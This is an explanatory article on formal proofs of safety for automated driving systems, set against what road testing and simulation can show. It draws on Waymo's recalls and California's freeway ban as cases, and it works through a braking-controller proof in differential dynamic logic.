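# Formal correctness guarantees for autonomous vehicles, and why they fail when scenarios or specifications change

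## What a correctness guarantee for a driving system says

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human at the controls, in conditions that the manufacturer has set. A correctness guarantee for one is a mathematical proof that it meets a stated requirement, such as never running into the car ahead, provided that stated assumptions about the vehicle and the traffic hold. The techniques come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that describes programs and machines mathematically and proves theorems about them. Engineers want proofs because tests cover only a sample of situations, and fatal crashes are so rare per kilometre that no practical amount of test driving can rule them out. No manufacturer has published such a proof for the whole driving system of a road vehicle. Researchers have proved parts of driving systems correct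 under certain conditions, and much of the debate about these proofs concerns those conditions.

### The stages of a driving system

Most driving systems divide the work into four stages. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) readings into a list of objects and lane markings, along with an estimate of the vehicle's position. Prediction estimates where other road users will go next. Planning determines what the vehicle will do, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

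*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes three layers of planning: a mission planner picks the route, a behavioural planner makes local decisions such as whether to enter an intersection, and a trajectory planner computes the path. The behavioural planner is usually a finite-state machine, which is a list of modes with rules for switching between them. A first design with fewer than five modes is easy to verify. Once developers have added fixes for the awkward cases they meet in testing, the same planner may need at least three interacting machines with more than 20 modes each, which makes over 8,000 combinations.

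In research on provably correct vehicles, "navigation" generally means planning and control, which is choosing a path through the perceived surroundings and following it, rather than the route guidance on a dashboard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, also excludes the choice of destinations and waypoints from the driving task. A proof about navigation assumes that the list of objects supplied by perception is correct, or correct within a stated error, so it does not account for a cyclist that perception misses.

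The division into stages is also becoming less clear. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys end-to-end systems, in which developers train the stages together, as neural networks, to improve the final plan. Many of these systems keep internal representations of lanes and objects, but these are learned, and nobody has written down which properties each part's output must have for the next part to work correctly.

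### The form of a guarantee

Every proof of this kind needs three inputs. The specification is a requirement written so precisely that a proof can show whether a system meets it. The model is the mathematical description of the vehicle, its controller and its surroundings. Environment assumptions are stated limits on what roads, weather and other road users may do. The result has the form of a conditional:

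*For every behaviour of the model: if it begins in an allowed starting state and the environment assumptions hold, then it meets the specification.*

Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, give the standard notation. Let Σ_C be the model running under controller C, let L(Σ_C) be the set of all behaviours it can produce, and let φ be the specification. The guarantee is then

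∀ρ ∈ L(Σ_C): ρ ⊨ φ

or, in words, every behaviour ρ in the set satisfies φ. The environment assumptions sit inside the model. For each state and each command, the model contains a set of possible next states, and the surroundings may pick any of them. If the model lets pedestrians walk at up to 5 km/h, the set holds every position a pedestrian could reach at that speed and none that would take a run. Where the modeller can attach probabilities to the next states, a weaker guarantee is available, that the specification holds with probability at least 1 − ε, but somebody then has to justify the probabilities.

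EU law contains a requirement with almost exactly this structure, although nobody has to prove it. When another vehicle cuts in, a driverless vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is at least v/(2b) + r + t/2, where v is the closing speed, b the braking deceleration (6 m/s² for a vehicle whose passengers all wear seat belts), r a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and t the 0.3 seconds the brakes need to build up to full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the minimum is 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. "No collision" is the specification, the braking figures are a small model of the vehicle, and the limits on timing and visibility are environment assumptions.

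### Why an unconditional guarantee is impossible

No controller can guarantee that a car moving at any speed will never collide, without assumptions about the car's surroundings. A car moving at speed v with maximum braking b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, even with no reaction time. If the surroundings may do anything, an obstacle can appear closer than that, across the full width of the road. At 60 km/h with braking of 6 m/s², the car needs 23 metres to stop, so it hits an obstacle that appears 10 metres ahead at about 45 km/h. Even a parked car cannot have an unconditional guarantee if the specification also counts being hit from behind.

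EU rules require an autonomous vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the rules require only that the vehicle cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

Automated parking is an exception. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires a self-parking vehicle, which may drive at no more than 30 km/h, to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything that crosses, cuts in or stands in its path. The clause has no time threshold. If it is read literally, no moving vehicle can comply, because even a car at 30 km/h needs about 8 metres to stop on the braking figures above. A neighbouring clause adds conditions by having the manufacturer specify the safety distance, the matching maximum speed and the smallest road user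 that the system has to detect.

Some of a guarantee's conditions appear in the driving system's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer sets the limits of this domain, such as "no snow", and the vehicle must recognise when it reaches them and stop in a safe place. But an operational design domain is usually much less detailed than the assumptions of a proof. For example, a proof about following distance needs a figure for how hard the lorry ahead can brake, which "dry motorway in daylight" does not provide.

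### How a valid proof can be about the wrong thing

A proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the inputs, but any of those inputs can fail to match real road conditions while the proof remains valid.

The model may not match the vehicle. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system". If the model assumes braking at 6 m/s² but a wet road allows only 3 m/s², the stopping distance from 60 km/h, including delays, grows from 27 metres to about 50. A car that keeps the proved distance will not be able to stop in time.

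Subtler errors arise when components interact. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a vehicle with a path planner, a safety system that braked hard when the vehicle strayed from its path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited the steering rate at low speed to protect the mechanism. Each component was simple on its own. On a tight turn into traffic beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit kept the vehicle from following its path, so it drifted towards the barrier and the safety system braked. The lower speed tightened the steering limit further, and the vehicle could stutter in the middle of the intersection. An analysis traced the problem to poorly chosen parameters for the shape of the planned paths, rather than to a flaw in the software design. A proof about the planner alone that assumed the vehicle follows any path it receives would have missed this problem.

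When an environment assumption fails, the theorem that depends on it remains true, because a conditional statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, but it no longer guarantees anything about the situation. For example, a theorem that assumes pedestrians walk at 5 km/h does not cover a child who runs into the road at 10 km/h. The vehicle will not detect that the assumption has failed unless the developers have added a separate check.

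The specification can also leave out something people care about or make demands that cannot all be met. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore's official driving handbooks, one of which recommends a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, while the other forbids crossing a solid double white line. If a car is badly parked in a narrow lane beside such a line, no way of passing it satisfies both rules. If the specification contains only these two rules and a ban on collisions, a car that stops behind the parked vehicle and stays there forever is provably correct.

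That car has met a safety requirement ("something bad never happens") but failed a progress requirement ("something good eventually happens"), which computer scientists call a liveness requirement. Yin and colleagues write the usual combination for a robot as F Goal ∧ G ¬Bad, which means that the robot must eventually reach the goal and always stay out of the bad region. A safety violation happens at a definite moment, such as the moment of impact, but a progress violation can't be pinned to any moment because the car might still move off in the next minute. Progress also takes stronger assumptions to prove. Proving that the car never hits the parked vehicle requires knowing how the car brakes, while proving that it arrives requires assuming that the lane will clear. A proof of safety alone is a modest achievement, partly because it needs weaker assumptions and partly because a car can satisfy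 many safety specifications by standing still.

### Proving a design, or computing one

Engineers can obtain a guarantee through verification or synthesis. In verification, they check whether all behaviours of an existing controller in the model meet the specification. The check either confirms that they do or produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that ends in a violation. In synthesis, an algorithm takes the model and the specification and computes a controller that is correct by construction. If no such controller exists, the algorithm returns evidence of that.

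Engineers can learn more from a failed synthesis than from a failed verification. A counterexample in verification may mean only that this controller is bad. But no controller could satisfy the Singapore rules with a progress requirement added, so a failed synthesis would show the engineers that their requirements are at fault. Synthesis does not protect against a wrong model, because the algorithm optimises the controller for whatever model of the surroundings it is given. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues suggest that designers often gain more from writing down the model and the specification, and finding the conflicts early, than from the final theorem.

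### What developers offer in place of proof

Manufacturers submit a safety case to regulators. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as a set of claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim might be that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. Narrower claims about braking, detection or maintenance support it, and these rest on test results, simulations, hazard analyses and audits. A formal proof could be evidence for a narrower claim, for example that the planner always keeps enough distance to stop. The proof's assumptions would then become claims that need their own evidence from tests or traffic data.

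The EU's performance requirements and its rules for assessing a manufacturer's safety concept do not require a formal proof. The European Commission treats risk as unreasonable if its overall level is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable service, and gives one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) as an indicative criterion. This criterion is an average, whereas a proof covers every behaviour of a model. A system could meet the average and still consistently crash in one rare situation, which is presumably why the manufacturer must also show that risk is no higher than with manual driving in each safety-relevant scenario.

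The approval authority examines the case through spot checks and tests. It checks that the argument is understandable and logical, drives the vehicle on a track and in traffic, and simulates faults in individual units. Manufacturers may support the case with simulation and mathematical models, but simulation cannot replace the required physical tests. A manufacturer that departs from the regulation's scenario parameters, such as those in the cut-in formula, must document its assumptions and back them with data from vehicles in service. That clause is the most promising in the regulation for the use of proofs, because it already accounts for the possibility that an assumption turns out false after approval.

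The new United Nations rules go further in the same direction. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. One of the two instruments, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect in a country only through that country's own rules.

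NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, lists the draft regulation's main contents, which include a safety management system, requirements for the test environment, a valid safety case and monitoring after deployment, but not formal proof. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the UN proceedings, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained at a session in March that both texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reported that the January draft used a competent and careful human driver as its standard. That standard gives an assessor room for judgement, but somebody would have to turn it into a specification, with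 distances, speeds and reaction times, before a proof could begin.

The drafting is still unsettled. In documents that GlobalAutoRegs lists from October 2026, British officials point out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment, and vice versa. The Netherlands has proposed that regulators govern AI in vehicles through manufacturers' internal processes, in line with the industry safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, partly so that an updated AI model would not need a new approval.

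In the United States, NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary framework for evaluation and oversight. In July 2026 the agency began collecting comments on an update to its guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and verification methods. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

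## What testing can show, and the situations it has missed

Developers test a driving system by letting it drive on roads and in simulation and measuring its failures per mile. Fatal crashes are so rare that a small fleet must drive for years to estimate their rate reliably, and that estimate applies only to the kind of driving the fleet has already done.

### The miles needed to rule out a failure rate

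Suppose a vehicle fails at an average rate of r failures per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is then

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If a fleet fails at an average rate of r per mile, the probability that it drives n miles without a failure is e^(−rn). After n miles without a failure, a tester can reject any r for which this probability is below 5%. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so a fleet has to drive about 3/r miles without a failure to exclude a failure rate of r at 95% confidence.

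Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published the best-known version of this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

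That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If one person dies during testing, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, enough to expect about 96 deaths at the human rate. Showing that a vehicle meets the European Commission's indicative limit of one death per ten million hours would take 30 million hours of driving without a death.

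Fleets have grown since 2016. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives a figure of 4,488 vehicles for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Divided among that many cars, 275 million miles is about 61,000 miles each, which a busy taxi can cover in a year or so, so the size of the total is no longer the main objection to relying on test miles.

### Why old miles may not count for new driving

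The formula assumes that a single rate r applies to every mile, past and future. In practice r is an average over scenarios. Let w_s be the number of times per mile that the vehicle meets scenario s, and p_s the probability that it fails when it does. Then

r = Σ w_s · p_s

A road test measures this sum with the weights of the roads where it took place. A new city changes the weights, so a scenario too rare to matter in Phoenix may be common in Boston. A software update can change any of the p_s, including those for scenarios the old version handled thousands of times. Freeway driving adds scenarios that had zero weight in the city, such as a lane coned off beside fast traffic, and no number of city miles provides evidence about them.

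Waymo's release dates show how hard it is to drive enough test miles on one software release before the next replaces it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, lists a release dated 20 August 2025 that the company began replacing on 5 November, 77 days later. To reach 275 million miles on that release in that time, each of the 3,067 vehicles in the filing would have had to average nearly 50 mph around the clock.

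The places where Waymo's system drove also changed. The system had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, Government Technology reported. That November, the company began taking the public on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger operational design domain for Waymo the same month, according to the company's *Advice Letter 0004*.

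The old miles still have some value, since successive releases presumably share much of their code. A developer can also replay recorded drives through a new release, although the other road users in a recording do not react to what the new software does. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how Waymo enters new cities in steps, with closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. But developers have to judge how much of the earlier evidence carries over, because the 3/r formula cannot be used to work it out.

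### What crash rates and simulation establish

Defenders of test evidence can cite results that no proof has matched. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. Potter repeats these figures in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

A total of 100 million miles is more than enough to compare injury rates. Kalra and Paddock put human drivers at 77 injuries per 100 million miles. With that as a rough yardstick, 82% fewer would be about 14, and chance alone would almost never produce so large a difference. Waymo's own human benchmark may be somewhat off, since the two sets of crashes have to come from similar streets and be reported in similar ways. But it would have to overstate the human rate more than fivefold to account for the whole difference.

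Driving 100 million miles reveals little about whether a fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers. Human drivers would cause about one death over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would cause none about a third of the time.

There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often, on average, than human drivers do on comparable roads. This matters more to public health than any theorem about a braking controller. But the average includes only situations the cars have encountered and outcomes that count as crashes. It leaves out, for example, a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

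Simulation can reach rare situations sooner. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves when they were most likely to cause a crash. They made the training "dense" by using only these critical moments and leaving out the uneventful ones, which make up most of ordinary driving and add nothing to the training.

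Staging danger so often would exaggerate the crash rate, so the method corrects for it. Let P(x) be the probability of a sequence of events x in ordinary traffic and Q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. The estimated rate is

average over simulated runs of [1 if x ends in a crash, otherwise 0] × P(x)/Q(x)

If a certain cut-in happens in one of every 10,000 encounters on real roads but the simulation stages it in one of every ten, each simulated crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. Feng and colleagues reported that their method reached an estimate between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary test driving. At that rate, 275 million test miles would become between 2,750 and 275,000. They also ran a real automated car on test tracks among virtual traffic.

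The correction depends on P, which the researchers have to estimate from recordings of real traffic. If P assigns zero probability to a police officer waving cars through a red light, any crash this causes in the simulation has a weight of zero. Like the environment assumptions in a proof, P limits which situations the result covers.

Other testers look for failures without estimating how common they are. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, tested the planner of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. From the code, they identified 80 possible transitions between driving modes, which they combined with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles. Their program then altered the scenarios step by step, keeping the variants that came closest to trouble. In 20,635 tests it found 520 hazardous behaviours, which the researchers traced by hand to 15 root causes. They patched four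 of these, which removed the problems with no apparent side effects.

This method finds bugs efficiently but gives no information about the bugs that remain. The tests exercised 63% of the planner's decision outcomes (the true and false branches at each decision in the code), so more than a third were never tested. Even full coverage could miss bugs, because a branch that works at one speed or fog density may fail at another.

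SafePlanner also depended on a definition of failure. It counted a test as failed if the car collided, got stuck or didn't complete its route. A car that drove past a school bus's extended stop arm and finished its route on time without a collision would not meet any of these criteria. Testing therefore needs a specification almost as much as proof does, and both miss failures that the specification leaves out.

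Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* that "people carry out tests until they've exhausted their resources and patience."

### Alice: sound components that failed together

Alice, the vehicle from the previous section that stuttered beside a concrete barrier, was the California Institute of Technology's entry in the 2007 Urban Challenge. DARPA, the US defence research agency, organised this competition for driverless vehicles on mock city streets. The team had tested Alice over hundreds of miles and extensively in simulation. The fault came to light at the qualifying trials, and Alice did not reach the final.

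Alice's software was the same as before, but the trials combined a tight turn, a low speed and a nearby obstacle. Earlier tests had covered each of these conditions, though apparently not all three together in the way that set off the fault. The number of combinations grows much faster than any test programme, so faults in how components interact can survive long testing.

Proof is a good way to find this kind of error. After the competition, Wongpiromsarn, Mitra, Richard Murray and a colleague modelled Alice's planner and steering controller as one system. They derived geometric conditions on the planned paths and proved by hand that a vehicle stays safe and makes progress when its paths meet them. Checking the original path parameters against those conditions would have exposed the fault before the trials. The proof required no assumptions about traffic beyond those the Caltech team already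 had in 2007, but it did require the model to include the limit on steering rate, which a proof about the planner alone would have left out.

### School buses: an update that changed an old behaviour

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of a fault in its August software release. The software had long included a feature for moving out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the system could wrongly classify a Waymo car waiting at a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would move off to clear the way. Waymo knew of no collisions connected with the fault, but it knew of 12 traffic citations, all dated between 25 September and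 14 November.

So only one component, the prediction method, was new; the roads, the buses and the priority feature had not changed. The 100 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by July could not have exposed the fault because, according to the company, the behaviour began with the August release.

The rule that the cars broke is easy to write down. In a letter to Waymo in December 2025, NHTSA defined the behaviour under investigation in four parts. One of them, passing a school bus at any time while its stop arm is extended, is almost a specification already:

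G (stop arm extended → the car does not pass the bus)

where G means "at all times". Another part, passing a bus whose behaviour is "indicative of preparation to load or unload passengers", would need much more work before anyone could prove anything about it.

Whether a proof of the rule would have caught the fault depends on how prediction was modelled. If the model had allowed the prediction component to return any output, including a false report that the car is in the bus's way, a verifier would have found a short counterexample in which the stop arm is out, the false report arrives and the car moves off. It could have found this before August, since the priority feature was already in place. If the model had instead ruled out such false reports, the proof would have succeeded, and the August update would have broken that assumption without changing the planner's code.

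A planner built on the cautious model must behave safely whatever the predictor reports, so it cannot make much use of predictions. This is a drawback in many ordinary manoeuvres that depend on predictions, such as merging, but it matters little for a car that only has to stay where it is.

Waymo installed a fix on all the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The new software gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over moving out of the way, as the specification requires. But most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo declared the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has opened a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the remedy was adequate.

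NHTSA's query is not a finding that Waymo's software fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, notes that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

No change to the planner would have removed the cause of one later incident. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then prompted a remote assistance worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker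 answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

A proof of the stop-arm rule could easily have missed this too, because it would have needed an assumption about what a remote worker may answer, and the natural one is that the answer is true. The theorem then holds, and the car still passes the bus. If the proof allowed for false answers, it would fail until the designers forbade the car to move on a remote answer that contradicts its own view of the signals. That failure would be useful, but someone would first have had to think of treating the worker as part of the system.

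Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. Human drivers often break this law, and Waymo's Safety Board reviewed figures on how often they do before it decided on the December recall. Even a fleet that breaks the law less often than human drivers on average could repeat the same error at every bus that triggers it.

### A hidden officer and a flooded lane

In November 2026 Waymo recalled its software again because of how its cars responded to people directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before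 filing the recall.

The situation was new in that the source of an instruction disappeared while the instruction still applied. Two similar-looking specifications treat this case differently. The first requires the car to stay stopped whenever it detects an officer signalling it to stop. A car that sets off as soon as a van hides the officer satisfies that requirement, and a proof would confirm it. The second requires a car that has received a stop signal to stay stopped until it receives a signal to go, so the software has to remember the instruction.

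If the engineers had written the requirement with memory and used a model in which any object may vanish from the list at any moment, a verifier would have found the error at once. With the simpler requirement, or with a model in which officers never disappear, the proof would have missed the error, as the tests did. But the requirement with memory would also make the car block the junction indefinitely if an officer left without signalling "go".

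Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads, a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. The error was in the car's response rather than its perception. A proof could have caught the error if the specification had covered standing water, but not if it had covered only vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings.

Waymo did not have a permanent remedy ready. As an interim measure, according to NHTSA, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps. In a formal proof, this corresponds to strengthening an assumption about the environment. Keeping the cars away from places where deep water was likely made them less likely to drive into it. This is a legitimate repair and usually the fastest one available, but the service no longer covers the places and weather that the new assumption excludes.

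### Closed freeway lanes and California's ban

Waymo's cars began driving into roadworks less than six months after the company launched its freeway service. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off a lane and into active roadworks.

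The company said that in the Bay Area events the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The filing covers 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driving on freeways without a human driver.

The two causes have different implications for proof. If perception fails to recognise a closure, the planner receives a list that shows an open lane, and the car drives into the roadworks even though the proof about the planner remains valid. The missing assumption is that the system can recognise closures. Both the test record and the proof would have relied on this assumption, and neither would have established it.

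A proof can catch the error in priorities if the specification ranks the rules correctly. If the specification forbids only collisions, a car that swerves through the cones into an empty lane to avoid a slow lorry can be proved correct. If it also forbids ever entering a closed lane, the verifier will report a conflict whenever that lane is the only way to avoid a crash. The engineers would then have to decide which rule takes priority and when, but they would at least do so before the first car reached the cones.

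The remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and started to resume freeway driving on 25 June. After this recall, Philip Koopman questioned in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* how the company validates its rapid software fixes, and asked whether a move to end-to-end machine learning had made such fixes harder to get right. The filings do not show whether it had. If it had, that would also limit what a proof could do, because a verifier cannot examine how two rules are ranked if the ranking exists only in a neural network's weights.

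The problem came back in the autumn. According to Rivers, the documents for the next recall list eight events involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. Potter reported that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

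On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called them an imminent hazard because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, and it noted that the Burlingame incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It filed the new recall on 19 November without a finished remedy and is keeping its cars off freeways in the interim.

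These events also undermine the mileage formula's assumption that failures are independent. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next to arrive probably will too. Human drivers make more varied mistakes. A thousand passes by a fleet through the same roadworks are therefore closer to one independent test than to a thousand.

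To get its freeway permission back, Waymo must give the DMV enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. ABC News did not report how much evidence would be enough, but the 3/r calculation gives an idea if we count closures instead of miles. To show at 95% confidence that Waymo's cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, they would need to encounter about 3,000 different closures without wrongly entering one, using the same software throughout.

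## Proving a braking controller safe with a theorem prover

A proof can cover every speed and distance in a model, including combinations no test fleet has encountered. For a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle, the proof takes a few lines of algebra, and a computer can check every step. But after a small change to how the model describes the obstacle, the same check can also pass a proof for a controller that hits the obstacle.

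### One program for the software and the car

A braking controller makes a decision many times a second, and between decisions the car moves according to the laws of motion. A proof that the car stops in time has to deal with both. Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, surveys a logic that he developed for such combinations, called differential dynamic logic. Its users describe the controller and the car together in a hybrid program, which mixes ordinary program steps with differential equations. There are only a few kinds of step:

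| Step | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | gives x the value of e |
| x := ∗ | gives x any value at all |
| ?P | continues if P is true, and otherwise discards the run |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | changes x along a differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| α ; β | runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α∗ | repeats α any number of times |

When a program leaves a choice open, the proof must cover every option, and engineers use open choices for whatever they cannot predict. For example, the earlier assumption that pedestrians walk at up to 5 km/h becomes "s := ∗; ?(0 ≤ s ≤ 5)", which excludes runs with a faster pedestrian from the model.

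The logic has two operators for making claims about a program. [α]P means that P is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one. A safety guarantee then has the form

initial condition → [program] requirement

which is the conditional guarantee from the first section in another notation. The car may move for any length of time within a control cycle, and the program may stop after any number of cycles, so every moment of a drive is the end of some run. "After every run" therefore amounts to "at all times".

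### A car and a stationary obstacle

In Platzer's example, a car approaches a stoplight at position m. A stationary obstacle works the same way. The car is at position x and has speed v. In each cycle, the controller either brakes at rate b or, if a test called *ok* allows it, accelerates at rate a. The car then moves for at most T seconds before the next decision:

( ((?ok; u := a) ∪ u := −b); t := 0; x′ = v, v′ = u, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T )∗

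Here u is the chosen acceleration and t is a clock. The condition v ≥ 0 stops the car from reversing when it brakes for too long. The requirement x ≤ m means that the car must never pass the obstacle's position.

No onboard computer reacts instantly, and the distance a car covers between two decisions can determine whether it stops in time. The model accounts for this delay with the limit T, which makes the proof harder than it would be for a controller that reacts instantly.

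Because a, b, T and m stay symbolic throughout the proof, one proof covers every car and every obstacle position. Engineers put in the numbers afterwards.

### The three obligations of a loop invariant

The controller may run for millions of cycles, so nobody can check them one by one. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every control cycle. It has to meet three obligations:

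1. The initial condition implies the invariant.
2. If the invariant is true before a cycle, it is true after the cycle.
3. The invariant implies the requirement.

The obvious candidate is the requirement itself, x ≤ m, but it fails the second obligation. A car that is one metre from the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies x ≤ m, and it will hit the obstacle whatever the controller does. The invariant has to rule out such states. Since the braking distance is v²/(2b), a better candidate is

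m − x ≥ v²/(2b)

or, in words, the gap is at least the braking distance. Platzer shows that this condition holds in exactly those states from which the car can still stop by braking.

The first obligation holds if the car starts with a large enough gap. A car parked anywhere before the obstacle meets this condition because its braking distance is zero. The third obligation holds because v²/(2b) is never negative, so m − x cannot be negative.

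The second obligation splits into two cases, one for each option the controller has. If it brakes for t seconds, the car covers vt − bt²/2 metres and slows to v − bt. The invariant is still true afterwards if

m − x − vt + bt²/2 ≥ (v − bt)²/(2b)

The right-hand side expands to v²/(2b) − vt + bt²/2. The terms containing t cancel on both sides, leaving m − x ≥ v²/(2b), which was true before the cycle. So braking always preserves the invariant.

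If the controller accelerates, the car covers vt + at²/2 metres and reaches speed v + at. Both grow with time, so the worst case is a full cycle of T seconds. The invariant survives if

gap ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

This is the test *ok* that the controller needs. The first two terms are the distance covered during the cycle, and the third is the braking distance from the higher speed. The engineers can take the test directly from the second obligation instead of guessing it.

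Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and every 0.1 seconds its controller chooses whether to accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 6 m/s². If it accelerates, the car covers 2.01 metres during the cycle and then needs 34.0 metres to stop from 20.2 m/s, so it may accelerate only if the gap is at least 36.0 metres. Braking immediately from 20 m/s would take 33.3 metres, and the other 2.7 metres allow for one cycle of acceleration before the controller can brake. With a cycle of half a second, the minimum gap would be 47 metres. A wet road changes the braking rate b, and a later section explains how that affects the proof.

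The controller brakes earlier than it has to. At a gap of 35.5 metres, the car could hold its speed for one more cycle and still stop in time, but this controller can only accelerate or brake, so it brakes. Engineers could add holding speed as a third option, with its own test and its own case in the second obligation.

A controller that never moved the car would also satisfy x ≤ m. To rule that out, Platzer uses the ⟨ ⟩ operator in a second formula to state that, for every point on the road, some stoplight position allows the car to pass that point. This shows that the car can make progress but doesn't guarantee that it will.

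### What the prover automates

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic. *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2017) describes how the prover and its users divide the work. The prover takes a formula apart by fixed rules. For example, [α ∪ β]P is equivalent to [α]P and [β]P together, which is why the second obligation split into a braking case and an accelerating case. Where a differential equation has a simple solution, the prover can replace the equation with the solution. These steps eventually leave a set of inequalities between real numbers.

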